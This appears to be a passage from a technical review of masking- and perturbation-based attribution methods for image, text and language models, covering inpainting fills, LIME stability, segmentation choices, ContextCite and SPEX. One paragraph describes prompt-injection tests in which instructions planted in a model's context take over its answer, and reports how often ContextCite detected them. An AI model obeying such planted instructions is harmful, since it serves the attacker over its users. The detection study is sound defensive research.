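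To check how well each fill removes an object, researchers replaced the birds in 1,000 photographs with each fill and measured how often a classifier still named the right species. It was right for 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the grey ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones. Random noise gave the lowest figure, 4.4%. But noise also makes an image hard to classify for other reasons, so a low figure doesn't prove that a fill is good.

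### When the inpainter restores the object

A better generator does not necessarily remove objects more reliably. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, replaced LIME's fill with LaMa, a newer inpainter, and called the result LILI. In a photograph of three rose hips, the mask left only thin remnants of the fruit visible at its edge, and LaMa used these to paint the rose hips back in. To prevent this, LILI can enlarge every hidden superpixel by a few pixels on each side.

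LaMa's fill was correct under the conditional definition, because the most plausible content between visible edges of rose hips is more rose hips. Enlarging the mask works by hiding more of this evidence, so the score no longer reflects the superpixel alone. A larger mask also doesn't help when the evidence is farther away. In the version of the car example where the model needs both wheels, ordinary occlusion gives each wheel a score of 0.6. But if the inpainter can redraw a missing wheel from the rest of the car, hiding either wheel leaves the output at 1.0, and both wheels score 0.

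Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations of a classifier on real and altered images. Lower values mean that the two sets are more alike. They explained predictions of InceptionV3 on ImageNet and used 100 images for everything except the FID:

| Method | Fill | FID | Saliency metric, mean | Agreement between runs | Seconds per image |
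|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Superpixel's mean colour | 30.5 | −1.625 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | −1.637 to −1.744 | 0.723 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | LaMa | 6.7 | −1.692 to −1.816 | 0.852 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

(LIME-G is Agarwal and Nguyen's version of LIME. The ranges cover mask enlargements from 0 to 8 pixels.)

LaMa's images were much more realistic, but the explanations improved only modestly. LILI's best mean score was 0.19 lower than LIME's, while the scores for the middle half of the images spanned more than 1. LILI's mean was best when the masked regions were enlarged by 3 pixels and worst when they were enlarged by 8, even though 8 pixels successfully removed the object in the paper's illustrations.

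DeepFill's images were less realistic than those filled with plain mean colours, which counts against the idea that DeepFill helps LIME by making the images realistic. But the earlier study had compared it with grey, which may be a worse fill than each superpixel's own colour. Plain LIME also gave the most consistent rankings over ten runs, whereas Agarwal and Nguyen had found inpainting more stable. Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting adds variation because the content of a hidden superpixel depends on which other superpixels are hidden, while a constant colour is always the same.

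### The generator's own habits

An explanation made with an inpainter depends on both the classifier and the inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen found that inpainting made LIME more stable mainly on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while plain LIME was more stable on birds and medium-sized objects. They attribute this difference to what their inpainter, DeepFill, fills in well, so the quality of an attribution map can depend on the subject of the photograph for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

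They raise a related problem with FIDO's supporting objective, which hides the background and keeps the object. Inpainters mostly learn to fill gaps from their surroundings, and when DeepFill filled in the backgrounds of 50 bird photographs, it added feathers and beaks. A classifier might then recognise the bird from the fill instead of the selected region.

Gaps in a generator's training data can be useful for removing objects. Lindl and colleagues' copy of LaMa was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, so it may tend to replace an unfamiliar object with scenery. That removes the object effectively, but it is a poor estimate of what ImageNet photographs would contain in that place. An inpainter that matched the conditional distribution more closely would restore more objects.

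Most of these methods also use only one fill for each mask. If half of the plausible fills leave a class probability at its original value of 0.9 and the other half lower it to 0.1, the average drop is 0.4, but any single fill gives a drop of either 0 or 0.8. Averaging ten fills, as prediction difference analysis does, reduces the standard error to about 0.13. LIME is less affected by this sampling error because it hides each superpixel in about 500 masks, with different surroundings each time. DeepFill and LaMa still return only one fill for each mask, so they don't show how much the plausible fills vary.

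### Diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion can produce more realistic fills than DeepFill or LaMa. They start from random noise and remove it gradually over many steps. To inpaint, they repeatedly restore the known pixels along the way, so that only the hidden region is new. *IS-Diff* (2025) reports that this often causes mismatches between the known and generated parts, and that it may fail when the hidden region is large. LIME and RISE usually hide about half of the image, so they need the large fills that are difficult for these models.

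*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) ran into similar limits when using Stable Diffusion to test attribution maps. The test fills the removed area with content from the class the classifier ranked second. It covers only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, which excludes some of ImageNet's finer distinctions, and it replaces at most 50% of the image. Above that limit, Stable Diffusion often just added another object.

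Removing one object at a time is easier. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, studied a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. They outlined the seals in 44 test images and had Stable Diffusion replace them with ice or water. In 36 of the images, the detector then found nothing. The mean confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.11. (The paper gives the 0.11 as the mean for the eight images with remaining detections, but the detector's threshold was 0.40, so it is probably the mean for all 44.)

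Aghakishiyeva and colleagues conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seals rather than their surroundings. Removing the seals shows that something inside their outlines matters, but it removes colour and texture along with shape, so it can't show which of these the detector used. Covering the seals with a grey patch might also have ended most of the detections. The evidence about the surroundings is stronger. When the researchers pasted the original seals onto 15 new backgrounds, detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 images (6%), although the rate on beaches was 32%.

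They also tried to replace the seals with boats. Only 20 of the 44 attempts produced a plausible boat, and the detector still reported a seal in half of those 20. The researchers suggest that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. But the generator had to fit each boat into a seal's outline, so some of the boats may have looked like seals. In one case, the detector found no seal in one replacement but reported one with a confidence of 0.45 in another that looked similar.

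Diffusion also takes far more computation. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite five days on one A100 graphics card for 50,000 images, or about 8.6 seconds each. At that rate, the fills would take 2.4 hours for LIME's usual 1,000 masks and 19 hours for 8,000 RISE masks. They recommend the technique for investigating failures and validating a model, not for routine use.

*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) applies Stable Diffusion 2 to images that accompany a question. A segmentation model finds about seven objects in each image, few enough to keep the computation manageable. The paper rejects blur and flat colour because of their side effects. For each region, another model is given the masked image, the question and the correct answer, and lists what should or shouldn't appear in the picture to make that answer false. Stable Diffusion then fills the region according to the list, so the fill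 isn't meant to be typical of what might be there. A change in the output shows that some edit to the region can change the answer, whereas prediction difference analysis set out to estimate an average over plausible contents.

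## How much do the results depend on the random seed and the choice of regions?

Two runs of LIME on the same photograph can highlight different superpixels because each run draws different random masks. More queries reduce this sampling noise, but they don't remove differences caused by settings, such as the width of LIME's kernel or the share of regions that a mask hides. With more queries, the estimate converges to a value that depends on these settings. That value also depends on how the image is divided into regions, because the division determines what each score refers to.

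### Repeated runs on one input

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same input and counted how often each feature ranked among the top few. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into electronics and cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one message, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. For another, it picked words that had little to do with either topic.

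Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores the risk of reoffending. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including age and race. They call these explanations trustworthy, partly because they varied so little. However, another of their experiments, described below, shows that LIME can repeatedly select the wrong features.

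The amount of noise depends on the method. On tabular data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Among the image methods, RISE converges more slowly than the total Sobol index, as earlier sections showed. In an extreme case from Tan and colleagues, two LIME explanations of the same photograph had a Jaccard overlap below 0.4 even with 16,384 masks. They used the L2 distance, which lets the penalty outweigh the data, so this figure doesn't apply to the software's default settings.

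### How many masks are enough?

The number of masks required by Garreau and Mardaoui's convergence theorem grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels. Doubling the number of superpixels requires at least 128 times as many masks, while halving the permitted error requires 4 times as many. The theorem gives a worst-case guarantee, not a recommended number of masks.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, offer a more practical estimate. Their BayesLIME computes a credible interval for each coefficient, which is a range that contains it with a chosen probability, and BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP. After a trial run with $S$ masks, the number of further masks needed for an interval of $\pm W$ is

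$$G = \frac{4 s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/q)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the surrogate's average weighted squared error in the trial, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a mask, and $q$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. (The paper calls $W$ the width of the interval, but the formula makes it half the width.)

In the car example with equal weights, the surrogate is off by 0.15 on every output, so $s^2$ is 0.0225. A precision of ±0.05 then requires about 140 masks in total, and ±0.01 requires about 3,500. The formula doesn't include the number of regions, but it is an approximation that requires many more masks than regions.

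For one COMPAS record, LIME produced contradictory rankings with 100 and 2,000 perturbations. With 100 perturbations, the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature came first, but with 2,000, one feature was clearly ahead.

These intervals account only for sampling noise. In the car example, the interval for a wheel narrows around 0.3 as more masks are sampled, but the surrogate still misses every output by 0.15. Slack and colleagues therefore report the surrogate's error separately. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) studies confidence intervals for importance averaged over a population. This average can be precise even when individual explanations are noisy.

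### Stopping rules

The number of samples can also depend on the results so far. *S-LIME* (2021) uses a hypothesis test to choose the number of perturbations. StableSHAP, from *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), samples until the top $K$ features are in the correct order with a chosen probability. It takes more samples for features whose order is still uncertain. In one example, marital status ranked first by such a wide margin that its first 100 samples were enough. The total sample counts were similar to the defaults in the shap software. A variant based on KernelSHAP gave more stable rankings but sometimes failed to converge.

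Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable, because every check is another chance to be misled. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this for experiments that alter a network's internals, using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at once with probability $1-\delta$. For results between 0 and 1, a simple version is

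$$\hat\theta_n \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

where $\hat\theta_n$ is the average after $n$ results and $\pi$ is the usual constant. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so the total risk of error stays within the limit however often one looks.

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 results, this interval is ±0.095. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the same kind of interval is ±0.043. Reaching that precision with constant checking takes about 5,800 results. The bound would also work for RISE scores that use on/off masks, because those scores are also averages.

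### Settings that change the answer

Zhang and colleagues tested LIME on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the inputs into six groups, and in each group a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times at one point in each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features the tree split on instead of the three that determined the label.

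For tabular data, LIME creates its samples by adding random changes to the input. When Zhang and colleagues made these changes ten times smaller for one point, LIME identified the right three features. Drawing more samples at the original setting would have made LIME's answer more repeatable, but still wrong about which features mattered near that point.

For images, the kernel width plays a similar role. Tan and colleagues replace LIME's weights with a different way of drawing masks that gives the same limit under their kernel. Each superpixel stays visible with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the width. With 60 superpixels, a width of 1 hides about 16 per mask, and a width of 0.5 hides about one, which is close to occlusion. At 0.25, a given superpixel is hidden about once in nine million draws. Almost every query would then use the unmasked image, so agreement between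 runs would mean little.

### The same car with different regions

The car example shows the effect of the choice of regions without sampling noise. The table gives the exact scores after merging two of the four regions.

| Division | Occlusion | LIME, very wide kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate regions | Wheels 0 and 0, windscreen 0.3 | Wheels 0.3 and 0.3, windscreen 0.3 |
| Both wheels together | Wheels 0.6, windscreen 0.3 | Wheels 0.6, windscreen 0.3 |
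| One wheel with the windscreen | Merged region 0.3, other wheel 0 | Merged region 0.6, other wheel 0.3 |

Occlusion misses the wheels when they are separate regions but detects them when they are merged into one. If one wheel is instead merged with the windscreen, LIME ranks that wheel above the other, although the model treats both wheels alike.

### Segmentation and smoothing against the choice of method

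To find out which choices matter most, Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, took the RISE procedure apart and varied each step. Their more than 300 combinations covered:

- regions from a 7 by 7 grid or from SLIC, a superpixel algorithm, set to 49 segments
- several ways of drawing masks, with 50 to 8,000 masks
- the arithmetic of prediction difference analysis (PDA), LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and an older method called CIU
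- one score per region, or a smoothed map with a score for each pixel

The smoothing gives each pixel a weighted average of the region scores, with more weight on regions whose soft-edged masks dim that pixel more.

They explained predictions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, which took nearly a billion queries. To score a map, they hid the pixels in order of importance, once starting with the least important and once with the most important, and subtracted the second area under the curve from the first. Higher is better. These are the averages in percentage points, with Gaussian smoothing of the masks:

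| Regions and scores | PDA | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, per region | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Grid, per pixel | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, per region | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, per pixel | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Switching from a grid with region scores to SLIC with pixel scores adds between 2.7 and 3.7 points, while the four methods in any one row differ by at most 1.3. (CIU scored lower, but the researchers tested it only with masks that hide or keep a single region.) The comparison supports their claim that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the method, but the way of drawing masks made a larger difference than any of these:

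| Masks | PDA | LIME | KernelSHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 random | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 random | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 400, nearly full and nearly empty first | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

With only 50 random masks, the results depend heavily on the method, because LIME and KernelSHAP must estimate about 50 numbers from 50 outputs. The masks in the last row imitate KernelSHAP's default sampling, but even KernelSHAP did better with random masks. On a 49-cell grid, a budget of 400 masks is used up partway through those that hide or keep exactly two cells, so the masks may have covered some cells much more often than others.

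The score is computed by masking the image with a constant colour, so some maps may score higher for reasons unrelated to the model. Pihlgren and Främling also warn that nobody knows whether maps with higher scores are more useful to people.

### Scanned documents

Superpixel algorithms group pixels by colour and position, which makes little sense on a page of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used invoices, budgets and forms to test LIME on a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents by type. They compared superpixels with plain grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. They measured agreement as the average rank correlation between runs.

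| Regions | Agreement | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, background as one region | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

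Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from the number of regions. The 4 by 4 grid was the most stable; it ignores the layout of the page, but it has only 16 scores to estimate. Agreement rose as Telnoff and colleagues increased the number of masks from 100 to 8,000, and divisions with fewer regions stabilized with fewer masks. A fine division therefore needs more queries, but a coarse one can be too crude to show what the model uses, even if its scores stabilize quickly.

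Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores, but adding the background as a region made both scores much worse. If the rest of the page stays visible throughout the test, that may explain some of the text boxes' lead.

Earlier researchers had found that classifiers trained on this collection often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. When they used text boxes as regions, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. When they used SLIC regions instead, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15 documents, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39.

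They think SLIC merges the small code with the background and so dilutes its importance. But hiding a merged region still hides the whole code. The shape-detector result suggests that SLIC may instead split the code across several superpixels, which could be a better explanation. They selected the 15 documents using the text-box result, so the count excludes any codes that only SLIC found. Covering only the code and rerunning the classifier would show directly how much the code matters.

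### Blood cells and noisy digits

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared superpixel algorithms on microscope images of blood cells infected with malaria. For 85 correctly classified images, they measured the Jaccard overlap between LIME's top superpixel and the area people had marked as relevant.

| Algorithm | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
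| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

They tuned every algorithm except the default quickshift to maximise this overlap, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the algorithms would do on new images. Agreement with people also isn't evidence of what the classifier used. The two quickshift rows do show, however, that the settings of one algorithm can matter as much as the choice between algorithms.

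A small change to the image can also move the superpixel boundaries. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and compared automatic regions with regions drawn around the digit by hand. Under strong noise, the maps based on hand-drawn regions changed less. But Hryniewska and colleagues point out that a person who overlooks a lesion in a medical image won't draw a region around it.

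### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they describe as a suggestion and not an agreed standard. Their two worked examples use an exact method and integrated gradients, so neither illustrates how to report random masks. A LIME map needs at least these details:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Regions | Quickshift with its parameters, 58 superpixels |
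| Baseline | Each superpixel's mean colour |
| Mask distribution | Each superpixel kept with probability 0.5 |
| Number of queries | 1,000 per run |
| Seeds | 1 to 10 |
| Spread over repeated runs | Standard deviation of each coefficient |

Other researchers also need to know which output the map explains, which kernel and penalty the method uses, if any, and whether the plot smooths, clips or rescales the scores.

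Fixing the seed lets others reproduce a map exactly, but it also hides the sampling noise because every run uses the same masks, so measuring that noise requires several seeds. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tested a measure of how clearly repeated runs separate the features' scores. The number of runs made little difference for LIME and SHAP, although five runs seemed to overstate the separation on one dataset. Averaging ten maps made with different seeds also reduces the noise about as much as using ten times as many masks.

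In a study of many images, repeated runs on one image aren't independent evidence. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* handles the same problem in tabular data by resampling inputs to compute its confidence intervals, keeping each input's repeated runs together.

When two maps disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output over the same regions, then comparing their baselines and ways of removing features, and then measuring each map's error against a run with a larger budget. One should report that the methods disagree only if these checks find no difference.

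## Can the same masking be applied to text and to a network's internal features?

Text already comes divided into words and sentences, so it needs no segmentation algorithm, but it has no equivalent of grey or blur. A network's internal units are also easy to list and can be set to any value. The earlier estimators apply to both almost unchanged. The hard parts are choosing what to replace the masked parts with and, for model-generated text, deciding which output to record.

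### Three ways to hide a word

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example for a sentiment classifier. One can delete a word and close the gap, put a special token in its place, or let a language model suggest another word:

| Hidden word | Deleted | Special token (shown as a gap) | A possible suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | Her acting fails to impress | Her acting ___ fails to impress | Her acting rarely fails to impress |
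| fails | Her acting never to impress | Her acting never ___ to impress | Her acting never seems to impress |
| acting | Her never fails to impress | Her ___ never fails to impress | Her singing never fails to impress |

In the sentence "She never lied", deleting "never" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting either of the other words breaks the grammar. Deleting a word also moves every later word to a new position, whereas deleting patches from a vision transformer leaves the positions of the remaining patches unchanged.

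Replacing a word with a special token keeps the other words in position and marks that something is missing. BERT-style models are pretrained on text containing mask tokens, which may be why the mask token did well in Hase and colleagues' comparison. Some programs instead use the padding token, which normally fills short texts out to a common length. In Kang and colleagues' example, masking "never" still changes the classifier's prediction from positive to negative, because "fails to impress" remains.

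Replacing a word with a language model's suggestion keeps the text fluent, but changing "never fails to impress" to "never seems to impress" turns praise into harsh criticism. The score then measures the effect of adding "seems" as much as the effect of removing "fails". The language model may also suggest the original word again, which then scores zero, like the headlight that an inpainter redraws.

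Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, evaluated word scores with a test that doesn't require damaged text. They gave multilingual classifiers the same sentence pairs in English and in four other languages, matched the words across translations, and computed the rank correlation between the English scores and those in each other language. The correlation was 0.04 for LIME, 0.15 for occlusion and 0.23 for sampled Shapley values, while the best gradient method reached 0.72.

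These results are weaker evidence against masking than they appear. The best-scoring method multiplies each number in a word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) by its gradient and reports the overall size of the products, without a sign. Averaging the same products with their signs scored only 0.06. A method that reports the size of a layer's activations, whatever the predicted class, scored 0.70. Methods therefore seem to do well on this test when their scores follow some general property of words, such as whether a word carries content or is a function word like "the".

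### Scoring a generated answer

A classifier returns a number for each class, but a language model returns text, so one has to turn the answer into a number first. The usual choice is the log-probability of the original answer. One lets the model answer with the full input, keeps that answer fixed, and asks how probable the same words are when parts of the input are missing:

$$\log p(R \mid \text{masked input}) = \sum_i \log p(r_i \mid \text{masked input}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

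where $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the answer $R$. Each mask takes one pass through the model, with no new text to generate. To explain a single sentence of the answer, one adds up only the terms for its tokens and leaves the earlier part of the answer in place.

The log-probability of the original answer depends on its wording as well as its content. If hiding a passage makes the model likely to write "The capital is Paris" instead of "Paris is the capital", the log-probability falls even though both sentences mean the same thing. A fall also doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

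### ContextCite

Many language-model systems add documents to the user's question before the model answers. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of that context led the model to make a given statement. They distinguish this from finding passages that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and draws a false conclusion from it, the sentence caused the conclusion but does not support it.

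ContextCite is close to LIME. It usually treats each sentence as a region.

1. It keeps or deletes every sentence on the toss of a fair coin.
2. It records the log odds of the original statement. Unlike a probability, log odds have no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear formula better.
3. It fits a linear surrogate with the lasso penalty that K-Lasso uses to select superpixels. The nonzero coefficients are the attribution.

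The penalty lets ContextCite use very few masks. In one example, it used 32 masks for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but the lasso can estimate them approximately if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true for summaries and answers to questions.

ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the response's log-probability. Another checked whether the coefficients predicted the effect of further random deletions. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including deleting one sentence at a time, and more masks improved it. Adding up the model's attention weights worked nearly as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on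 Phi-3-mini. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B also favoured ContextCite.

The coefficients predicted the effects of random deletions less well when each region was a single word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

Low scores can be hard to interpret. For the statement that Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party of Australia, the highest coefficient was only 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top sentence behind a news summary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that low scores throughout would indicate that the model answered from what it learned in training, but repetition in the context can produce the same pattern. If any one of $k$ sentences is enough and each mask has a half chance of deleting each sentence, each gets a coefficient of only $1/2^{k-1}$ of the full effect, or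 a sixteenth for five sentences. More than a third of runs with 32 masks would never delete all five together. Repetition is plausible here because the article on Askin mentions "Askin and the Liberals" in a sentence that scored about zero. Deleting the whole article would show whether the model needed it.

ContextCite and leave-one-out scoring, which removes one source at a time, measure different quantities, although *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the first as an approximation of the second. In the car example, the wheels get credit only with coin-toss masks. *AttriBoT* speeds up the leave-one-out calculation, for instance by using a smaller model to select which sources to test with the large model.

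### Three uses of context scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the top-scoring sentences and asked it whether its earlier answer was correct. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than when it had the whole context. Its answers also improved when it answered again using only those sentences. They compared these results only with those from the full context, so other ways of selecting relevant sentences might help as much.

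They also planted instructions in the context that were meant to take over the answer, which is known as prompt injection. According to the main text, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time, but the results in the appendix are more mixed. For one optimised attack on Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack worked. For Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of handwritten attacks and 85% of optimised ones. Prompt injection is a favourable case for masking because a successful injection is a single passage with a large effect.

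### Interactions between words

An additive surrogate works badly for "never fails". Suppose that the classifier gives these probabilities of "positive":

| "never" | "fails" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.95 |
| Hidden | Kept | 0.05 |
| Kept | Hidden | 0.20 |
| Hidden | Hidden | 0.70 |

Occlusion gives the words 0.90 and 0.75, as if both were strong praise. LIME with a very wide kernel gives them 0.20 and 0.05. With $s = +1$ for a kept word and $-1$ for a hidden one, as in the section on Sobol indices, the output is

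$$f = 0.475 + 0.10\,s_{\text{never}} + 0.025\,s_{\text{fails}} + 0.35\,s_{\text{never}}\,s_{\text{fails}}$$

The last term accounts for 92% of the variance, and no list of single-word scores contains it.

SPEX estimates such terms for inputs with up to about 1,000 regions. It calls the coefficients a Fourier transform, but for on/off masks they are the same numbers as in this formula, apart from some signs. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and nearly four million groups of four, so SPEX can't test each group. It relies on most coefficients being close to zero and chooses its masks so that the large ones reveal themselves:

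1. It runs the model on 256 related masks. A transform of the outputs gives 256 totals, each of which adds up the coefficients of many different groups. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
2. It repeats the run with a fixed set of words flipped in every mask, so that kept words become hidden and hidden ones kept. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of the group's words.
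3. It reads off the group from the pattern of sign changes, subtracts its contribution and looks for the next one.

In the car example, flipping region 1 changes the sign of the terms for region 1 and the pair of wheels, and flipping region 2 does the same for region 2 and the pair. A coefficient that changes sign both times must belong to the pair. SPEX takes its flips from an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so it can identify a group even if some signs are wrong.

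With the settings in Kang and colleagues' main experiments, SPEX uses 31,488 queries for an input of 93 to 215 regions and 43,008 for one of about 1,000. Inputs of up to 14 words don't need SPEX, because testing every possible mask takes at most 16,384 queries, fewer than the 21,504 SPEX would use.

### Results for SPEX

Kang and colleagues used $R^2$ to measure how well each surrogate predicted the outputs for 10,000 new random masks. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the average every time and negative for anything worse. The "pairs" column gives the results for a regression that includes every pair of regions.

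| Task and number of regions | SPEX | Pairs | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | Too slow | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | Too slow | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | Too slow | 0.53 | −0.31 |

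(DROP and HotpotQA are question-answering datasets. Their answers came from Llama-3.2-3B, and the reviews went to a small fine-tuned classifier.)

Interactions clearly matter for these outputs, and pairwise interactions capture most of what LIME misses. KernelSHAP's weights favour masks that keep nearly everything or nearly nothing, whereas this test hides about half of the regions, so its negative values here don't show that its Shapley values are wrong. Text with half its words missing is unlike anything people write, so some of the interactions may exist only in garbled text. The Sobol method had a related problem with film reviews.

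Some of the groups make sense to a reader. For one HotpotQA question with 128 sentences, the strongest group of three was the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Given a photograph of a dog with a basketball, the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT answered "A dog playing with a basketball." Patches of the dog had positive interactions with patches of the ball, and patches of different parts of the dog had negative interactions with each other. As with the two wheels, a negative interaction suggests that either part is enough, and a positive one suggests that both are needed.

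Kang and colleagues also altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards that answer as a group. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely, which is plausible, but they didn't test it by rewording the puzzle without those words. Their one direct check was on Llama-3.2-3B, where several words in the last sentence had negative scores. Removing that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

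### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of queries by also assuming that if a group of regions has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. On 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and left out one member at a time. More than 80% of the resulting groups also had coefficients among the largest. The coefficients came from surrogates that SPEX had fitted well ($R^2$ above 0.9), so the figure may not hold for inputs where SPEX does badly.

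ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the coefficients exactly from the trees, without querying the model again. About 200 coefficients predict nearly as well as the full set. For 100 regions, the budgets that Butler and colleagues tried come to between 1,300 and 5,300 masks. They report that ProxySPEX matches SPEX with about a tenth of the queries.

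Its surrogates had an $R^2$ about 15% to 25% higher than a lasso's across four datasets. For one of these, the model being explained was CLIP, which compares images with captions, and the regions were both image patches and words. At these budgets, SPEX itself often did no better than the lasso.

A tree splits first on the region that helps most by itself, so it can miss a group of regions that have no separate effects. In the "never fails" example, a first split on "never" explains only 7.5% of the variance, but that is enough for the tree to find the rest by splitting next on "fails". If both separate effects were zero, no first split would look useful. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do poorly on such interactions.

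These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 work on vision-language models described above, such as TRACE, doesn't estimate interactions.

### Feature maps as masks

The same procedure also works inside a network. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM combine these maps into a heatmap using a weighted sum, as Grad-CAM does, but they compute the weights by masking instead of from gradients.

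Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as a mask on the input. The map's weight depends on how far the class score on the masked image exceeds the score for a blank one. Ablation-CAM leaves the input alone and sets one feature map at a time to zero. The weight is the relative fall in the class score:

$$w_k = \frac{f(x) - f(x \text{ with map } k \text{ set to zero})}{f(x)}$$

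Both methods then add up the feature maps using these weights and keep the positive part. They need access to activations but not to gradients. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 feature maps, so each method needs about that many runs, though Ablation-CAM reruns only the layers after the one it changes.

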